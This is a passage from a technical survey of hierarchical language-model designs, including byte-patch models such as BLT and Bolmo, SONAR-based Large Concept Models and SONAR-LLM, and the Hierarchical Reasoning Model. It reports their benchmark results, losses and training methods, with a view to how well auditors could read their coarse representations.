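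Training data may explain part of the gain on character tasks. One of the two benchmarks behind that average is CUTE, which tests whether a model can spell words and insert, delete, replace or swap letters and words. Bolmo scores 78.6% on it and the original Olmo 3 scores 56.9%, but Bolmo's training data included 75 million tokens of similar exercises. Edman and Fraser give 72.9% for the equivalent subword model. If that figure is for an Olmo 3 that received the same extra training, which seems likely, most of the improvement on CUTE came from the exercises.

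Bolmo's global model also remained compatible with Olmo 3, its source. Minixhofer and colleagues took the weight changes that had trained another copy of Olmo 3 to follow instructions and added them to Bolmo's global layers. Without further training, Bolmo's score on an instruction-following benchmark rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as that copy's 66.9%. An auditor who examines Bolmo's coarse stream is therefore seeing something close to the residual stream of a flat transformer. Bolmo's good performance is evidence that patch models can be useful, but not that a designed level organises its contents better.

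Bolmo generates text faster than Olmo 3 only when its patches average more than about 6.6 bytes, while Olmo 3's tokens average about 4.4 bytes. Minixhofer and colleagues warn that operation counts are a poor guide to actual speed, and their warning also applies to the savings that Pagnoni and colleagues calculated for BLT.

### Repairs to slow generation and stale patches

Generation is slow partly because the hardware must load a model's weights from memory every time the model runs. In the 3-billion-parameter BLT of Kallini and colleagues, stored at two bytes per parameter, running the encoder and global model once requires loading about 5.7 gigabytes. Running the decoder once requires only about 0.32 gigabytes, but it has to run for every byte of text.

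Fast Byte Latent Transformer addresses both drawbacks. In its diffusion version, the decoder starts with a block of 4, 8 or 16 blank positions and fills in several at a time. With blocks of four, it nearly matched BLT on translation and programming with less than half the estimated memory traffic. Blocks of 16 cut the estimated traffic by 87–92% but did worse on programming. The training also lowered MMLU scores when the models predicted one byte at a time, from 41.2% for BLT to 39.1% with blocks of four and 37.1% with blocks of 16.

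Another version keeps the original BLT and lets its small decoder continue past the end of a patch. The full model then checks the draft and accepts the bytes up to the first mismatch. This cut the estimated traffic by up to 77% with no loss in task performance. A third version, which drafts by diffusion and then checks, cut it by up to 81% and recovered some of the lost quality. Kallini and colleagues estimated all of these figures from how often each part runs and did not measure speed in an optimised system.

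Scratchpad Patching addresses patch lag, the delay inside long patches, which lowered scores in the experiments of Zheng and colleagues. With fixed patches of 16 bytes, the model averaged 48.0% on the eight language benchmarks, six points below the flat byte model. Extra runs of the global model inside the patches raised the average to 54.2%. On MBPP, they raised the score from 18.2% to 27.5%, above the flat byte model's 26.3%. With the extra runs, the model still needed about a third of the flat byte model's compute per byte, and its global model stored one sixteenth as many positions for later use.

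The extra runs increased training compute by 41–74% in the four designs for which Zheng and colleagues give figures. They therefore repeated the comparison at matched training compute, using four methods of placing boundaries. Scratchpads helped or made no difference with three of the methods and hurt performance with the fourth, H-Net's. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

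Once the models had scratchpads, the choice of boundary rule mattered much less, and fixed patches could compete with learned ones. This is good for efficiency, but it gives less reason to expect that optimising for performance will push patches toward words or other recognisable units, since a patch that ends after every eighth byte can do nearly as well.

### Where the byte-level layers go

In tests by Pagnoni and colleagues, BLT scored 99.9% on spelling words, compared with 1.1% for the subword model. But it averaged only 54.1% on CUTE as a whole and scored just 11.5% on swapping two letters, which is odd for a model that receives every letter separately. Edman and Fraser suspected that the hierarchy was the cause and trained small models from scratch to test this.

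Edman and Fraser trained 12-layer models with about 100 million parameters on a billion words of English, and 24-layer models with about 400 million parameters on four billion words. They placed the word-level layers early, in the middle or late in the network, or interleaved them with byte-level layers. As in SpaceByte, the word-level layers ran only at word boundaries.

They then continued the training in two ways. In the "Pure" setting, the models trained only on CUTE exercises, with 500 examples of each task, which shows roughly the best a design can do. In the "Diluted" setting, the exercises were mixed into ordinary text and made up 1% of the total. The results for the main 24-layer models follow, with speed and memory relative to the pure byte model.

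| Layout | Pure, % | Diluted, % | Training speed | Generation speed | Training memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 layers on bytes | 97.5 | 55.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 word-level layers, late | 91.7 | 51.2 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| 12 word-level layers, interleaved | 95.9 | 43.1 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| 12 word-level layers, middle | 94.3 | 40.7 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| 12 word-level layers, early | 96.3 | 30.5 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.65 |
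| 18 word-level layers, interleaved | 91.8 | 44.3 | 2.04 | 1.87 | 0.47 |
| 18 word-level layers, late | 91.4 | 38.7 | 2.04 | 1.87 | 0.47 |
| 18 word-level layers, middle | 91.6 | 26.4 | 2.04 | 1.87 | 0.47 |
| 18 word-level layers, early | 92.0 | 17.8 | 2.04 | 1.87 | 0.47 |
| Subword model | 46.4 | 33.1 | 3.21 | 3.62 | 0.52 |

The layout closest to BLT and Bolmo has one byte-level layer, then 18 word-level layers, then five more byte-level layers. It trained about twice as fast as the pure byte model with less than half the memory. With concentrated practice it reached 92.0%, so the hierarchy does not make the tasks impossible. But when the exercises were a small part of the training, its score fell to 17.8%, well below even the subword model's. Interleaving the same number of word-level layers with the byte-level layers gave 44.3% at the same speed, so Edman and Fraser recommend the interleaved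 layout when efficiency matters.

The 12-layer models show the same advantage for bytes. The pure byte model scored 94.0% and 31.2% in the two settings. The model with six early word-level layers scored 78.5% and 23.0%, and the one with ten word-level layers in the middle scored practically zero in both. The differences were much smaller on three general benchmarks, where the pure byte model averaged 41.2%, the one with ten word-level layers 39.8%, and the subword model 42.4%.

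To find out which part of a layer mattered, Edman and Fraser took the earlier 12-layer model with ten word-level layers and moved either the attention or the feed-forward networks of those ten layers back to the byte level. The Pure score rose from 0.0% to 64.0% with byte-level attention, but only to 1.4% with byte-level feed-forward networks.

This fits how a transformer works. To delete the "r" from "carton", a model has to copy the remaining letters from their old positions to new ones, and only attention can do that. When attention runs only at word boundaries, the model has few layers in which to move information between the letters inside a word.

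However, using byte-level attention throughout the network slows training. The 12-layer model that did so trained 1.31 times as fast as the pure byte model, compared with 2.17 times for the version with ordinary word-level layers. In the 24-layer experiments, an interleaved network did better. Only six of its layers combined byte-level attention with word-level feed-forward networks, and it trained 1.72 times as fast and scored 92.6% and 43.0%.

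The effect in larger models is less clear. Edman and Fraser point out that the layout closest to BLT gained only 4.1 points on average across the two settings when they made the model and its training data four times larger. But that comparison also raised the share of word-level layers from half to three quarters. With the share held at half, the gain is 12.6 points. The experiments also cover only English and one way of choosing boundaries, and the largest model is about a twentieth the size of the 8-billion-parameter BLT.

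### Bytes without patches

If byte-level attention is so useful, a designer could drop the coarse stream and run every layer on bytes. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the designers of HRM) compared flat byte models with flat subword models. To help the byte models, the team gave them the same kind of embedding for short strings that BLT uses. The team also sped up the start of their training. For the first 30% of the run, the model averaged the embeddings of four consecutive bytes and predicted the next four as an unordered group.

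The byte models had a lower loss in bits per byte than subword models with the same number of parameters, but a higher loss at every budget when training compute was equal. Both results occur because a byte model runs about four times as often on the same text, so it does more computation with each parameter and uses up its compute budget sooner. For a given budget, the best byte model was smaller than the best subword model and trained on about 3.2 times as much text per parameter.

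Much of the byte models' advantage over subword models of equal size comes from extra computation. When Wang and colleagues ran the subword models' layers four times, most of the gap in loss disappeared, and the subword models answered questions better than the standard byte models. The byte models also improved with a mixture of experts, which uses only some of the parameters at each position. A byte model of this kind in the 1-billion-parameter size class had a lower loss than an ordinary subword model with 3 billion parameters.

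On CUTE the byte models were far ahead at every size:

| Parameters | Subword, % | Byte, % |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 69.9 | 99.2 |
| 400 million | 70.8 | 99.2 |
| 700 million | 73.0 | 99.5 |
| 1 billion | 76.4 | 99.6 |
| 3 billion | 80.8 | 99.9 |

These models were trained on about the same amount of text at each size, so the byte models again used more compute. The scores are also not comparable with those of Edman and Fraser, who trained their models differently.

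At equal compute, then, BLT matches subword models, while flat byte models do worse. The coarse stream reduces the compute needed to work with bytes to a practical level, but makes the model somewhat worse at handling individual letters. The saving in compute is a good engineering reason to build a patch model, whether or not the coarse stream holds ideas or plans.

### Size and adoption

The largest of these models trained from scratch is BLT, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 4.5 trillion bytes. *Introducing TFree-HAT 7B* presents a slightly smaller model from the German company Aleph Alpha. The model groups bytes into words and was trained on English and German text. Abdessaied, Baranowski and colleagues report that this text contained nearly 4 trillion words. They also converted existing Llama 3.1 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to the same design.

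None of these is a leading public model. In December 2025 Minixhofer and colleagues wrote that all leading language models still relied on subword tokens, and in May 2026 Kallini and colleagues described the adoption of byte-level models as limited. Kallini and colleagues attribute this to the resources that long byte sequences require, especially during generation. Minixhofer and colleagues think byte-level research, which mostly trains new models from scratch, cannot keep up with the constant improvements in data and training that subword models receive. If they are right, conversion is the most likely way for patches to reach widely used models, and the coarse streams that auditors find in those models will have begun as flat transformers.

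## Levels made of sentences: concept models

Sentence-level concept models start from sentences, which people can read, and give each one a concept vector of fixed length. In a patch model, by contrast, each coarse vector covers only a few bytes and can't readily be translated into words. The concept vectors are the coarse stream, and the token-level activations in the decoder that turns them into words are the fine stream.

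### SONAR, a space of sentence vectors

Meta's Large Concept Model and several of its successors take their vectors from SONAR, an encoder and decoder that cover 200 languages. Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023), in *SONAR*, started from an existing translation model with 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers. The encoder turns a sentence of $n$ tokens into $n$ vectors. In an ordinary translation model the decoder attends to all of them, so a long sentence gets more room than a short one. SONAR replaces them with their average (mean pooling):

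$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i .$$

The resulting vector has 1,024 numbers, however long the sentence is. The decoder writes its output token by token, and this vector is the only information it receives about the original sentence. Duquenne and colleagues also tried taking the largest value at each position across the token vectors, which worked worse, and using the vector of an end-of-sentence token, which made training unstable.

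The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distance}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{denoising}} .$$

The translation loss rewards the decoder for producing a correct translation from the vector. A deep decoder can learn to turn two distant vectors into the same words, so this loss does not force a sentence and its translation to have similar vectors. The distance loss therefore penalises the squared distance between their vectors. A network trained only on the distance loss could reduce it to zero by giving every sentence the same vector, but then the decoder could not translate. The denoising loss trains the decoder to restore a sentence from the vector of a corrupted copy, which encourages the encoder to keep details.

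Duquenne and colleagues compared several mixtures. They measured reconstruction with BLEU, which scores the overlap in runs of words from 0 to 100. They also picked the English sentence with the nearest vector as each sentence's translation, and counted the errors. A harder version of this search adds English sentences with an altered name, number or causal relation. All figures are averages over the 200 languages.

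| Training losses | Reconstruction, BLEU | Search errors, % | Errors in the harder search, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 1.3 | 19.6 |
| Translation and plain reconstruction | 94.6 | 15.9 | 65.7 |
| Translation and denoising | 41.6 | 2.6 | 26.2 |
| Translation and distance | 27.2 | 1.3 | 14.3 |
| SONAR's mixture | 32.4 | 1.4 | 15.2 |
| SONAR's mixture, decoder trained further | 41.7 | 1.4 | 15.2 |

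The second row matters for anyone who hopes to read ideas from such vectors. A vector can preserve a sentence almost word for word and still be a poor guide to its meaning, at least if a good guide should place translations together. SONAR gives up exact wording to place them together. For instance, when a long sentence about a Canadian diabetes expert was decoded, every name was intact, but "chair" had become "chairman" and "cautioned" had become "warned". SONAR reconstructs English much better than the average language. On English web text, Barrault and colleagues measured a reconstruction score of 75.7, which rose to 87.5 after they trained the decoder on vectors with added noise.

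### The Large Concept Model and the averaging problem

In December 2024, Meta presented the Large Concept Model (LCM), which Barrault and colleagues built on top of SONAR. A program cuts each document into sentences and splits those longer than 200 characters, because SONAR reconstructs long sentences poorly. SONAR's encoder turns each piece into a vector. A transformer learns to predict the next vector from the preceding ones, and SONAR's decoder turns the prediction into text. Training the transformer does not change the weights of the encoder or decoder. Every training document ends with the sentence "End of text.", and generation stops when a predicted vector is close enough to that sentence's vector.

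The simplest version, Base-LCM, predicts a vector $\hat{x}_n$ and minimises its squared distance from the vector of the actual next sentence:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x}_n - x_n \rVert^2 .$$

This fails when a text could continue in more than one way. Suppose a story has reached "The vet examined the dog." In the training data, half of such stories continue with "The dog was healthy." and half with "The dog had a broken leg." Imagine that vectors have only two numbers, and that these sentences sit at $(3, 1)$ and $(-3, 1)$. A model that always predicts the healthy dog has a squared error of 0 half the time and 36 the other half, or 18 on average. A model that predicts the midpoint, $(0, 1)$, has an error of 9 every time. Training therefore favours the midpoint, though no sentence may correspond to it. The same holds for any number of continuations, since

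$$\mathbb{E}\lVert v - x\rVert^2 = \lVert v - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2 ,$$

and only the first term depends on the prediction $v$. The best prediction is the average of all the possible next vectors. A token-level model avoids the problem because it outputs probabilities. It can give "was" and "had" a half each after "The dog", and the program that generates the text picks one.

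The measurements of Barrault and colleagues fit this account. On web text, Base-LCM's predictions were closer to the true next vector than those of a better variant (a distance of 0.204 against 0.265). When the team decoded the predictions into sentences and encoded those sentences again, both distances were 0.261. Base-LCM's sentences also had almost no connection to the text before them. The team used the small language model GPT-2 to measure how much the ten preceding sentences raised the probability of the new one. The gain per token was $-0.105$ for Base-LCM and 1.134 for the better variant.

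#### Diffusion

That better variant uses diffusion, a method best known from image generators. During training, the model receives a mixture of the true vector $x^0$ and random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x^t = \alpha_t x^0 + \sigma_t \epsilon, \qquad \alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1,$$

and learns to recover $x^0$ from this mixture and the preceding sentences. To generate a sentence, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in 40 steps.

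The loss is still a squared error, so each prediction is still an average. But the average now depends on the noisy vector, and it shifts as the noise shrinks. In the example of the vet, suppose the first number of the noisy vector is 0.5. Early on, with $\alpha_t^2 = 0.01$, this is weak evidence for either sentence, and the best guess for the clean number is 0.45, near the midpoint. Once $\alpha_t^2$ has reached 0.5, the same first number is strong evidence for the healthy dog, and the best guess is 2.9. The steps therefore move the vector to one of the two sentences, and a different random start can lead to the other.

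Barrault and colleagues tried two layouts. The One-Tower model uses a single 32-layer transformer to process the preceding sentences and remove the noise. The Two-Tower model uses five layers for the first task and 13 more for the second. The two performed about equally well, and the team chose the Two-Tower layout for its large model because it needs less memory.

#### Quantised vectors

The other way to avoid the averaging problem is to turn prediction back into a choice from a list. The quantised variants do this by describing a SONAR vector in stages, using 64 codebooks that each contain 8,192 vectors. The first codebook supplies the entry nearest to the SONAR vector, the second supplies the entry nearest to the remaining error, and so on. The sum of the 64 entries approximates the original vector. A model can then predict one entry at a time. One variant computes a probability for every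 entry in the codebook, as a token-level model does for its vocabulary. Another predicts the remaining error as a vector and selects an entry close to it.

Even with all 64 codebooks, sentences decoded from the approximated vectors reached only about 70% of the reconstruction score of the original vectors. Barrault and colleagues suspect that this is because SONAR was not trained with quantisation in mind.

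### How the Large Concept Model compares with token-level models

For a controlled comparison, the team trained a small Llama-style model on the same text as the concept models, then trained all of them to write stories. ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference text's word sequence reappears in the output. The coherence score comes from a classifier trained to tell natural documents from ones with shuffled sentences.

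| Model | Trained parameters | ROUGE-L | Coherence, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-LCM | 1.6 billion | 23.7 | 0.482 |
| Quantised, probabilities over entries | 1.6 billion | 28.0 | 0.704 |
| Quantised, predicted vectors | 1.6 billion | 30.9 | 0.847 |
| Diffusion, Two-Tower | 1.6 billion | 33.6 | 0.938 |
| Diffusion, One-Tower | 1.6 billion | 33.4 | 0.968 |
| Token-level model | 1.4 billion | 34.9 | 0.984 |

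The token-level model performs slightly better than the best concept models, even though it has fewer trained parameters. The count for the concept models also excludes the frozen encoder and decoder.

The large version has 7 billion parameters, and Barrault and colleagues trained it on 2.7 trillion tokens, or 142 billion sentences. They compared it with public models of similar size, including Llama 3.1 8B. The fluency figure is the average probability that a sentence is acceptable English, as estimated by another classifier.

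| Task | ROUGE-L, LCM | ROUGE-L, Llama | Fluency, LCM | Fluency, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising CNN and Daily Mail articles | 36.5 | 35.0 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Summarising BBC articles (XSum) | 23.7 | 20.4 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Summarising long documents to a tenth | 29.4 | 42.9 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Expanding CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 30.9 | 37.8 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Expanding XSum summaries | 23.8 | 28.8 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

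On short articles, the LCM's summaries overlap more with human summaries than Llama's do, but they are less fluent. A classifier also rates them lower on capturing the main ideas (0.28 against Llama's 0.66 on XSum). Barrault and colleagues suggest that such classifiers may favour text from ordinary language models, and point out that human summaries also score below Llama's. This holds for the CNN and Daily Mail articles, where human summaries score 0.85 for fluency. But such a bias cannot explain the fluency gap on XSum, where human summaries score 0.99 and the LCM's score 0.68. The team also suggests that Llama's large lead on long documents may be partly because those documents were in its training data.

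One clear strength of the LCM is that it can be trained only on English and still work in other languages, because SONAR places translations close together. On news summaries in the six languages that both models officially support, the LCM averaged 20.2 on ROUGE-L and Llama averaged 19.7. The LCM also scored above 20 in languages with little training data, such as Burmese and Hausa.

Concept vectors can also save computation on long texts, because attention runs over sentences rather than tokens. The team calculated that, in theory, an ordinary model uses less computation only when sentences average fewer than about ten tokens.

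Barrault and colleagues also tried adding a level above the sentence. They trained a model to mark the end of each paragraph and then predict a plan vector, which is the SONAR vector of a short topic description. Llama 3.1 wrote these descriptions for the training data. When prompted to rate coherence, Llama gave the resulting texts 2.82 out of 5, against 2.74 without plans, a small but statistically significant difference. Still, this design comes closest to what an auditor would want, because the model has to put its plan into a separate vector before it writes the paragraph.

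Several of the LCM's weaknesses come from its sentence vectors. Barrault and colleagues added noise to the vectors of 50 million pieces of text and found many of them fragile, meaning that a small change made the decoder produce a quite different sentence. The most fragile 5% typically contained links, references, identifiers or numbers. Long sentences were more fragile than short ones, and some short technical phrases were fragile too. A token-level model assigns probabilities to a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens, and the common ones appear millions of times in its training data. Most sentences appear only once, and the LCM cannot assign probabilities to the possible next sentences. Barrault and colleagues think this lack of probabilities is most harmful in multiple-choice questions, code and mathematics, where accuracy matters more than a plausible paraphrase. They evaluated the model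 mainly on summarising and expanding texts, and write that it remains far from the leading models.

### SONAR-LLM: judging the vector by the words it produces

Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, kept the sentence vectors but changed the loss. Their transformer predicts one vector, $\hat{e}_t$, for the next sentence. The frozen SONAR decoder then computes a probability for each token of the actual next sentence, given this vector and the correct preceding tokens. The loss is the ordinary one for language models:

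$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{i} \log p_{\text{decoder}}\big(s_{t,i} \mid \hat{e}_t,\, s_{t,<i}\big).$$

Here $s_{t,i}$ is token $i$ of sentence $t$. The gradient passes back through the frozen decoder and updates only the transformer that predicted the vector. The model generates each sentence vector in one pass, without diffusion steps.

The new loss treats the vet's two possible findings differently. If the vector leads the decoder to give "was" and "had" a probability of one half each after "The dog", the loss on this token is 1 bit whichever sentence is correct. If the vector leads the decoder to give "was" 99% and "had" 1%, the loss is almost zero when the dog is healthy and 6.6 bits when it is not, or 3.3 bits on average. Training therefore favours a vector that leaves both findings possible, and the decoder chooses between them while writing. This produces better text than a meaningless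 average would, but it makes the vector a less complete record of the decision, which affects whether an auditor can trust the sentence decoded from it.

Dragunov and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 39 million to 900 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained token-level models and two kinds of LCM on the same stories, with three runs for each configuration. The parameter counts are for the token-level models; SONAR-LLM has the same depth and width but fewer trained parameters, about 700 million at the largest size, because its encoder and decoder are frozen. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, graded 512 stories per model, each continued from two opening sentences.

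| Largest models | Grammar | Creativity | Coherence | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level | 9.1 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| LCM with diffusion | 3.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| LCM with squared error | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

SONAR-LLM is far better than the two LCMs and clearly worse than the token-level model. However, it nearly matches the token-level model when they write only one sentence. Given the first two sentences of a story, both scored 39.4 on ROUGE-L when writing the third. One possible reason is that small errors in the vectors add up over a whole story.

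The diffusion LCM looks much weaker here than in the experiments of Barrault and colleagues, where it almost matched a token-level model for coherence. The scoring methods may partly explain the difference. Their coherence score came from a classifier trained to spot shuffled sentences, which can rate a dull or clumsy text highly if the order is plausible. Here, GPT-4o judged the texts more broadly. The models also differed in size and training data.

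Dragunov and colleagues also trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on a broader mix of texts and tested them on summarization. On XSum, SONAR-LLM scored 18.5 on ROUGE-L, compared with 20.2 for the token-level model and 12.0 for the diffusion LCM. It trailed the token-level model by more on CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose summaries tend to reuse the article's wording, scoring 15.5 compared with 19.3.

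SONAR-LLM was particularly weak at reproducing exact details. In a test of finding a number in a long text and repeating it, the model succeeded in 21.6% of cases after training on that kind of task, and in 41% when training also adjusted the decoder. Adjusting the decoder made no significant difference to the summaries. This matters for auditors because a model with a frozen decoder may get account numbers, dates and amounts wrong, and audits are often about these details.

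Making the models larger seems unlikely to close the gap by itself. Dragunov and colleagues fitted curves of the form $L(N) = aN^{-\alpha} + b$ to the loss $L$ of models with $N$ trained parameters. A larger $\alpha$ means that the part of the loss above the floor $b$ shrinks faster as models grow. The fitted $\alpha$ was 0.724 for the token-level models and 0.596 for SONAR-LLM. These are small models trained on simple stories, so the curves may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

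SONAR-LLM could still be worth using for long inputs. By a theoretical estimate, a version in the 600-million-parameter class needs less computation than a token-level model when inputs exceed about 4,096 tokens. But this estimate assumes that sentences average 60 tokens, three to six times the length Barrault and colleagues assume. With ordinary sentences, inputs would probably have to be longer before SONAR-LLM needed less computation.

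On this evidence, the first premise holds for sentence-level models only in a narrow range of uses. They can summarise short articles and transfer well between languages, but a token-level model of similar size would produce better stories, expansions and long summaries. LCMs are also hard for outsiders to inspect because Meta published the training code with the paper but no trained model.

### Better sentence vectors

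*Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) presents OmniSONAR, Meta's successor to SONAR. It covers about 4,200 language varieties, as well as computer code and mathematical expressions, two of the areas where SONAR was weak. Its training adds a contrastive loss, which pulls the vectors of translations together and pushes those of other sentences apart. Some of these other sentences are artificial examples that are almost correct translations, so the encoder learns to distinguish small differences in meaning. When searching for a sentence's translation, OmniSONAR makes half as many errors as the best earlier models on the original 200 languages.

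The same team trained a language model called Spectrum on only English text to process OmniSONAR vectors. It answered 61% of questions correctly on XBelebele, a reading test in many languages, and Janeiro and colleagues report a 16% improvement over Llama 3.2 3B. Reading comprehension is an easier use of sentence vectors than writing, because the model is given vectors from real sentences and does not have to predict them.

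*Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* extends the LCM to images and video by mapping them into the same space as sentences. The extended model still predicts the next vector by diffusion. The original LCM, trained only on English text, could already handle some visual tasks when given these image and video vectors.

### Concepts with learned boundaries

Much of the recent work no longer uses the sentence as the unit. Dynamic Large Concept Models learn where one concept ends and the next begins, as H-Net does for bytes. *One Model, Multiple Compute Budgets* (2026) describes how these models shift computation from the tokens to the shorter sequence of concepts. Their designers also studied how best to divide a compute budget between token-level and concept-level layers, and how much to compress the sequence.

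ConceptMoE, a later design, has a learned module that places the boundaries to meet a target compression ratio. It also uses a mixture of experts, so designers can hold both the total number of parameters and the computation per token steady, which makes comparisons with token-level models fairer. *One Model, Multiple Compute Budgets* trains a single model for several compression ratios, so that a user can choose how much computation to use. Because that choice makes the concepts coarser or finer for the same text, an auditor could not assume that a concept in this model always covers the same kind of unit.

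*Cola2* (2026) tests whether the choice of boundaries matters. With a compression rate of one half and at most four tokens per concept, learned boundaries scored 25.0%, random ones 20.6% and fixed ones 16.8%. Allowing up to eight tokens raised the score for learned boundaries to 29.4%, slightly above the 28.7% of a model without compression. Dynamic Large Concept Models control the compression rate by adding a term to the training loss, which competes with learning good vectors. At the same compression rate and four-token limit, that method scored 18.4%, compared with 25.0% for *Cola2*, which regulates the rate directly. These results are more favourable to learned boundaries than the experiments on byte patches with scratchpads, in which fixed patches did nearly as well.

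A related model, ConceptLM, predicts both tokens and concepts, which come from a discrete set and each cover several tokens. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026), adding two, six or ten concept-level layers raised average benchmark scores by 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 percentage points, respectively, over versions without them. The advantage in loss over the baseline grew as the training texts lengthened from 512 to 2,048 tokens, as one would expect if the concept level helps mainly with connections between distant parts of a text.

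*Cola2* and *One Model, Multiple Compute Budgets* date from October 2026, so designers are still developing concept models. But the concepts in *Cola2* are at most four or eight tokens long, shorter than a typical sentence. An auditor who managed to turn one back into text would get a phrase such as "had a broken leg" and would still have to work out how the model was using it.

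## Levels made by different update rates: two-timescale reasoning networks

Two-timescale networks keep the sequence at full length and separate their levels by how often each one changes. The best-known example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence presented in June 2025. Its slow state is the coarse stream and its fast state is the fine stream. Both contain one vector for every input position, so for a Sudoku grid each state has 81 vectors of 512 numbers. The coarse stream is coarse only in time, so an auditor has as many vectors to read there as in the fine stream. Unlike patch or sentence vectors, the coarse stream's vectors do not stand for longer pieces of the input.

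### Why the network repeats itself at two speeds

A flat transformer runs a fixed number of layers on every input, so it is poorly suited to puzzles that take long chains of trial and error. Recurrence, which means running the same layers repeatedly on their own output, adds depth without adding parameters. But the state of a recurrent network tends to settle, with each pass changing it less than the one before, and further passes soon have almost no effect.

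Wang and colleagues designed HRM to postpone this. The fast module runs several times while the slow state stays fixed, and the fast state moves toward an equilibrium that depends on the slow state. The slow state then changes, which gives the fast module a new equilibrium to move toward.

The idea of using two update rates comes from the brain, where higher cortical areas integrate information over longer periods and lower areas handle immediate sensory and motor detail. Brain rhythms also differ in speed, from slow theta waves at 4–8 cycles per second to fast gamma waves at 30–100. According to a footnote in the paper, though, the two modules are "conceptual abstractions" and do not map directly to particular rhythms.

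Wang and colleagues also compared the trained network with the mouse cortex. They used the participation ratio, which measures how many directions a set of activations spreads over:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. Activity that varies equally in ten directions has a ratio of 10, and activity that varies in only one has a ratio of 1. After training on Sudoku, the ratio was about 90 for the slow state and 30 for the fast state. In an untrained copy it was about 41 and 42. Higher areas of the mouse cortex also have higher ratios than lower ones. Wang and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and a count of directions can't tell an auditor what any of them represents. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, objects that such biological arguments make it hard to work out which parts of the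 design help.

### One segment, step by step

HRM has four learned parts: an input network $f_I$, a fast module $f_L$, a slow module $f_H$ and an output head $f_O$. Both modules are four-layer transformers that add their inputs together before processing them. HRM fills in the whole answer at once, unlike a text generator, so every position can attend to every other.

The input network first turns the puzzle $x$ into vectors, $\tilde{x} = f_I(x)$. The fast state then changes at every step. Step $i+1$ computes

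$$z_L^{i+1} = f_L(z_L^{i}, z_H^{i}, \tilde{x}).$$

The slow state changes only at every $T$-th step, right after the fast one:

$$z_H^{i+1} = f_H(z_H^{i}, z_L^{i+1}).$$

At all other steps it keeps its old value, so $z_H^{i+1} = z_H^{i}$.

One cycle consists of $T$ fast updates and one slow update. After $N$ cycles, the output head computes the answer from the slow state alone:

$$\hat{y} = f_O\left(z_H^{NT}\right).$$

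These $N$ cycles and the readout make up one segment. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, the experiments behind HRM's main results all used $N = 2$ and $T = 2$, which gives four steps.

| Step | Fast state | Slow state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $z_L^1 = f_L(z_L^0, z_H^0, \tilde{x})$ | Stays at $z_H^0$ |
| 2 | $z_L^2 = f_L(z_L^1, z_H^0, \tilde{x})$ | $z_H^2 = f_H(z_H^0, z_L^2)$ |
| 3 | $z_L^3 = f_L(z_L^2, z_H^2, \tilde{x})$ | Stays at $z_H^2$ |
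| 4 | $z_L^4 = f_L(z_L^3, z_H^2, \tilde{x})$ | $z_H^4 = f_H(z_H^2, z_L^4)$ |

The network receives the puzzle only through the fast module and computes its answer, $f_O(z_H^4)$, from the slow state alone. The segment takes six module runs, or 24 transformer layers.

HRM can run up to 16 segments on one puzzle, or $16 \times 24 = 384$ layers in all. Each segment starts from the two states that the previous one ended with. During training, the program scores the answer after every segment and updates the weights immediately. It then passes the two states on as constants, so no gradient flows back into earlier segments. This method, which Wang and colleagues call deep supervision, trains the network to improve on whatever state it receives.

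### The one-step gradient and its assumption

Training a recurrent network usually means storing every intermediate state and sending gradients back through all of them, so memory use grows with the number of steps. HRM sends gradients only through the last run of each module (the computation of $z_L^4$ and $z_H^4$ in the table) and treats everything earlier as constant.

The justification assumes that the state has reached a fixed point, where another cycle would leave it unchanged. If $F$ stands for a full cycle and $\theta$ for the weights, then $z^* = F(z^*; \tilde{x}, \theta)$. Differentiating both sides gives

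$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial \theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}, \qquad (I-J)^{-1} = I + J + J^2 + \cdots,$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of $F$ with respect to the state. The one-step gradient keeps only the first term of the series, $I$.

For example, suppose $z$ is a single number and each pass computes $F(z) = 0.5z + \theta$. Repeated passes approach $z^* = 2\theta$, so the true gradient is 2. The one-step gradient has the right sign but is only 1, half the correct size, because it counts only the effect of $\theta$ in the last pass. If the factor were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the true gradient would be 10 and the one-step gradient would still be 1.

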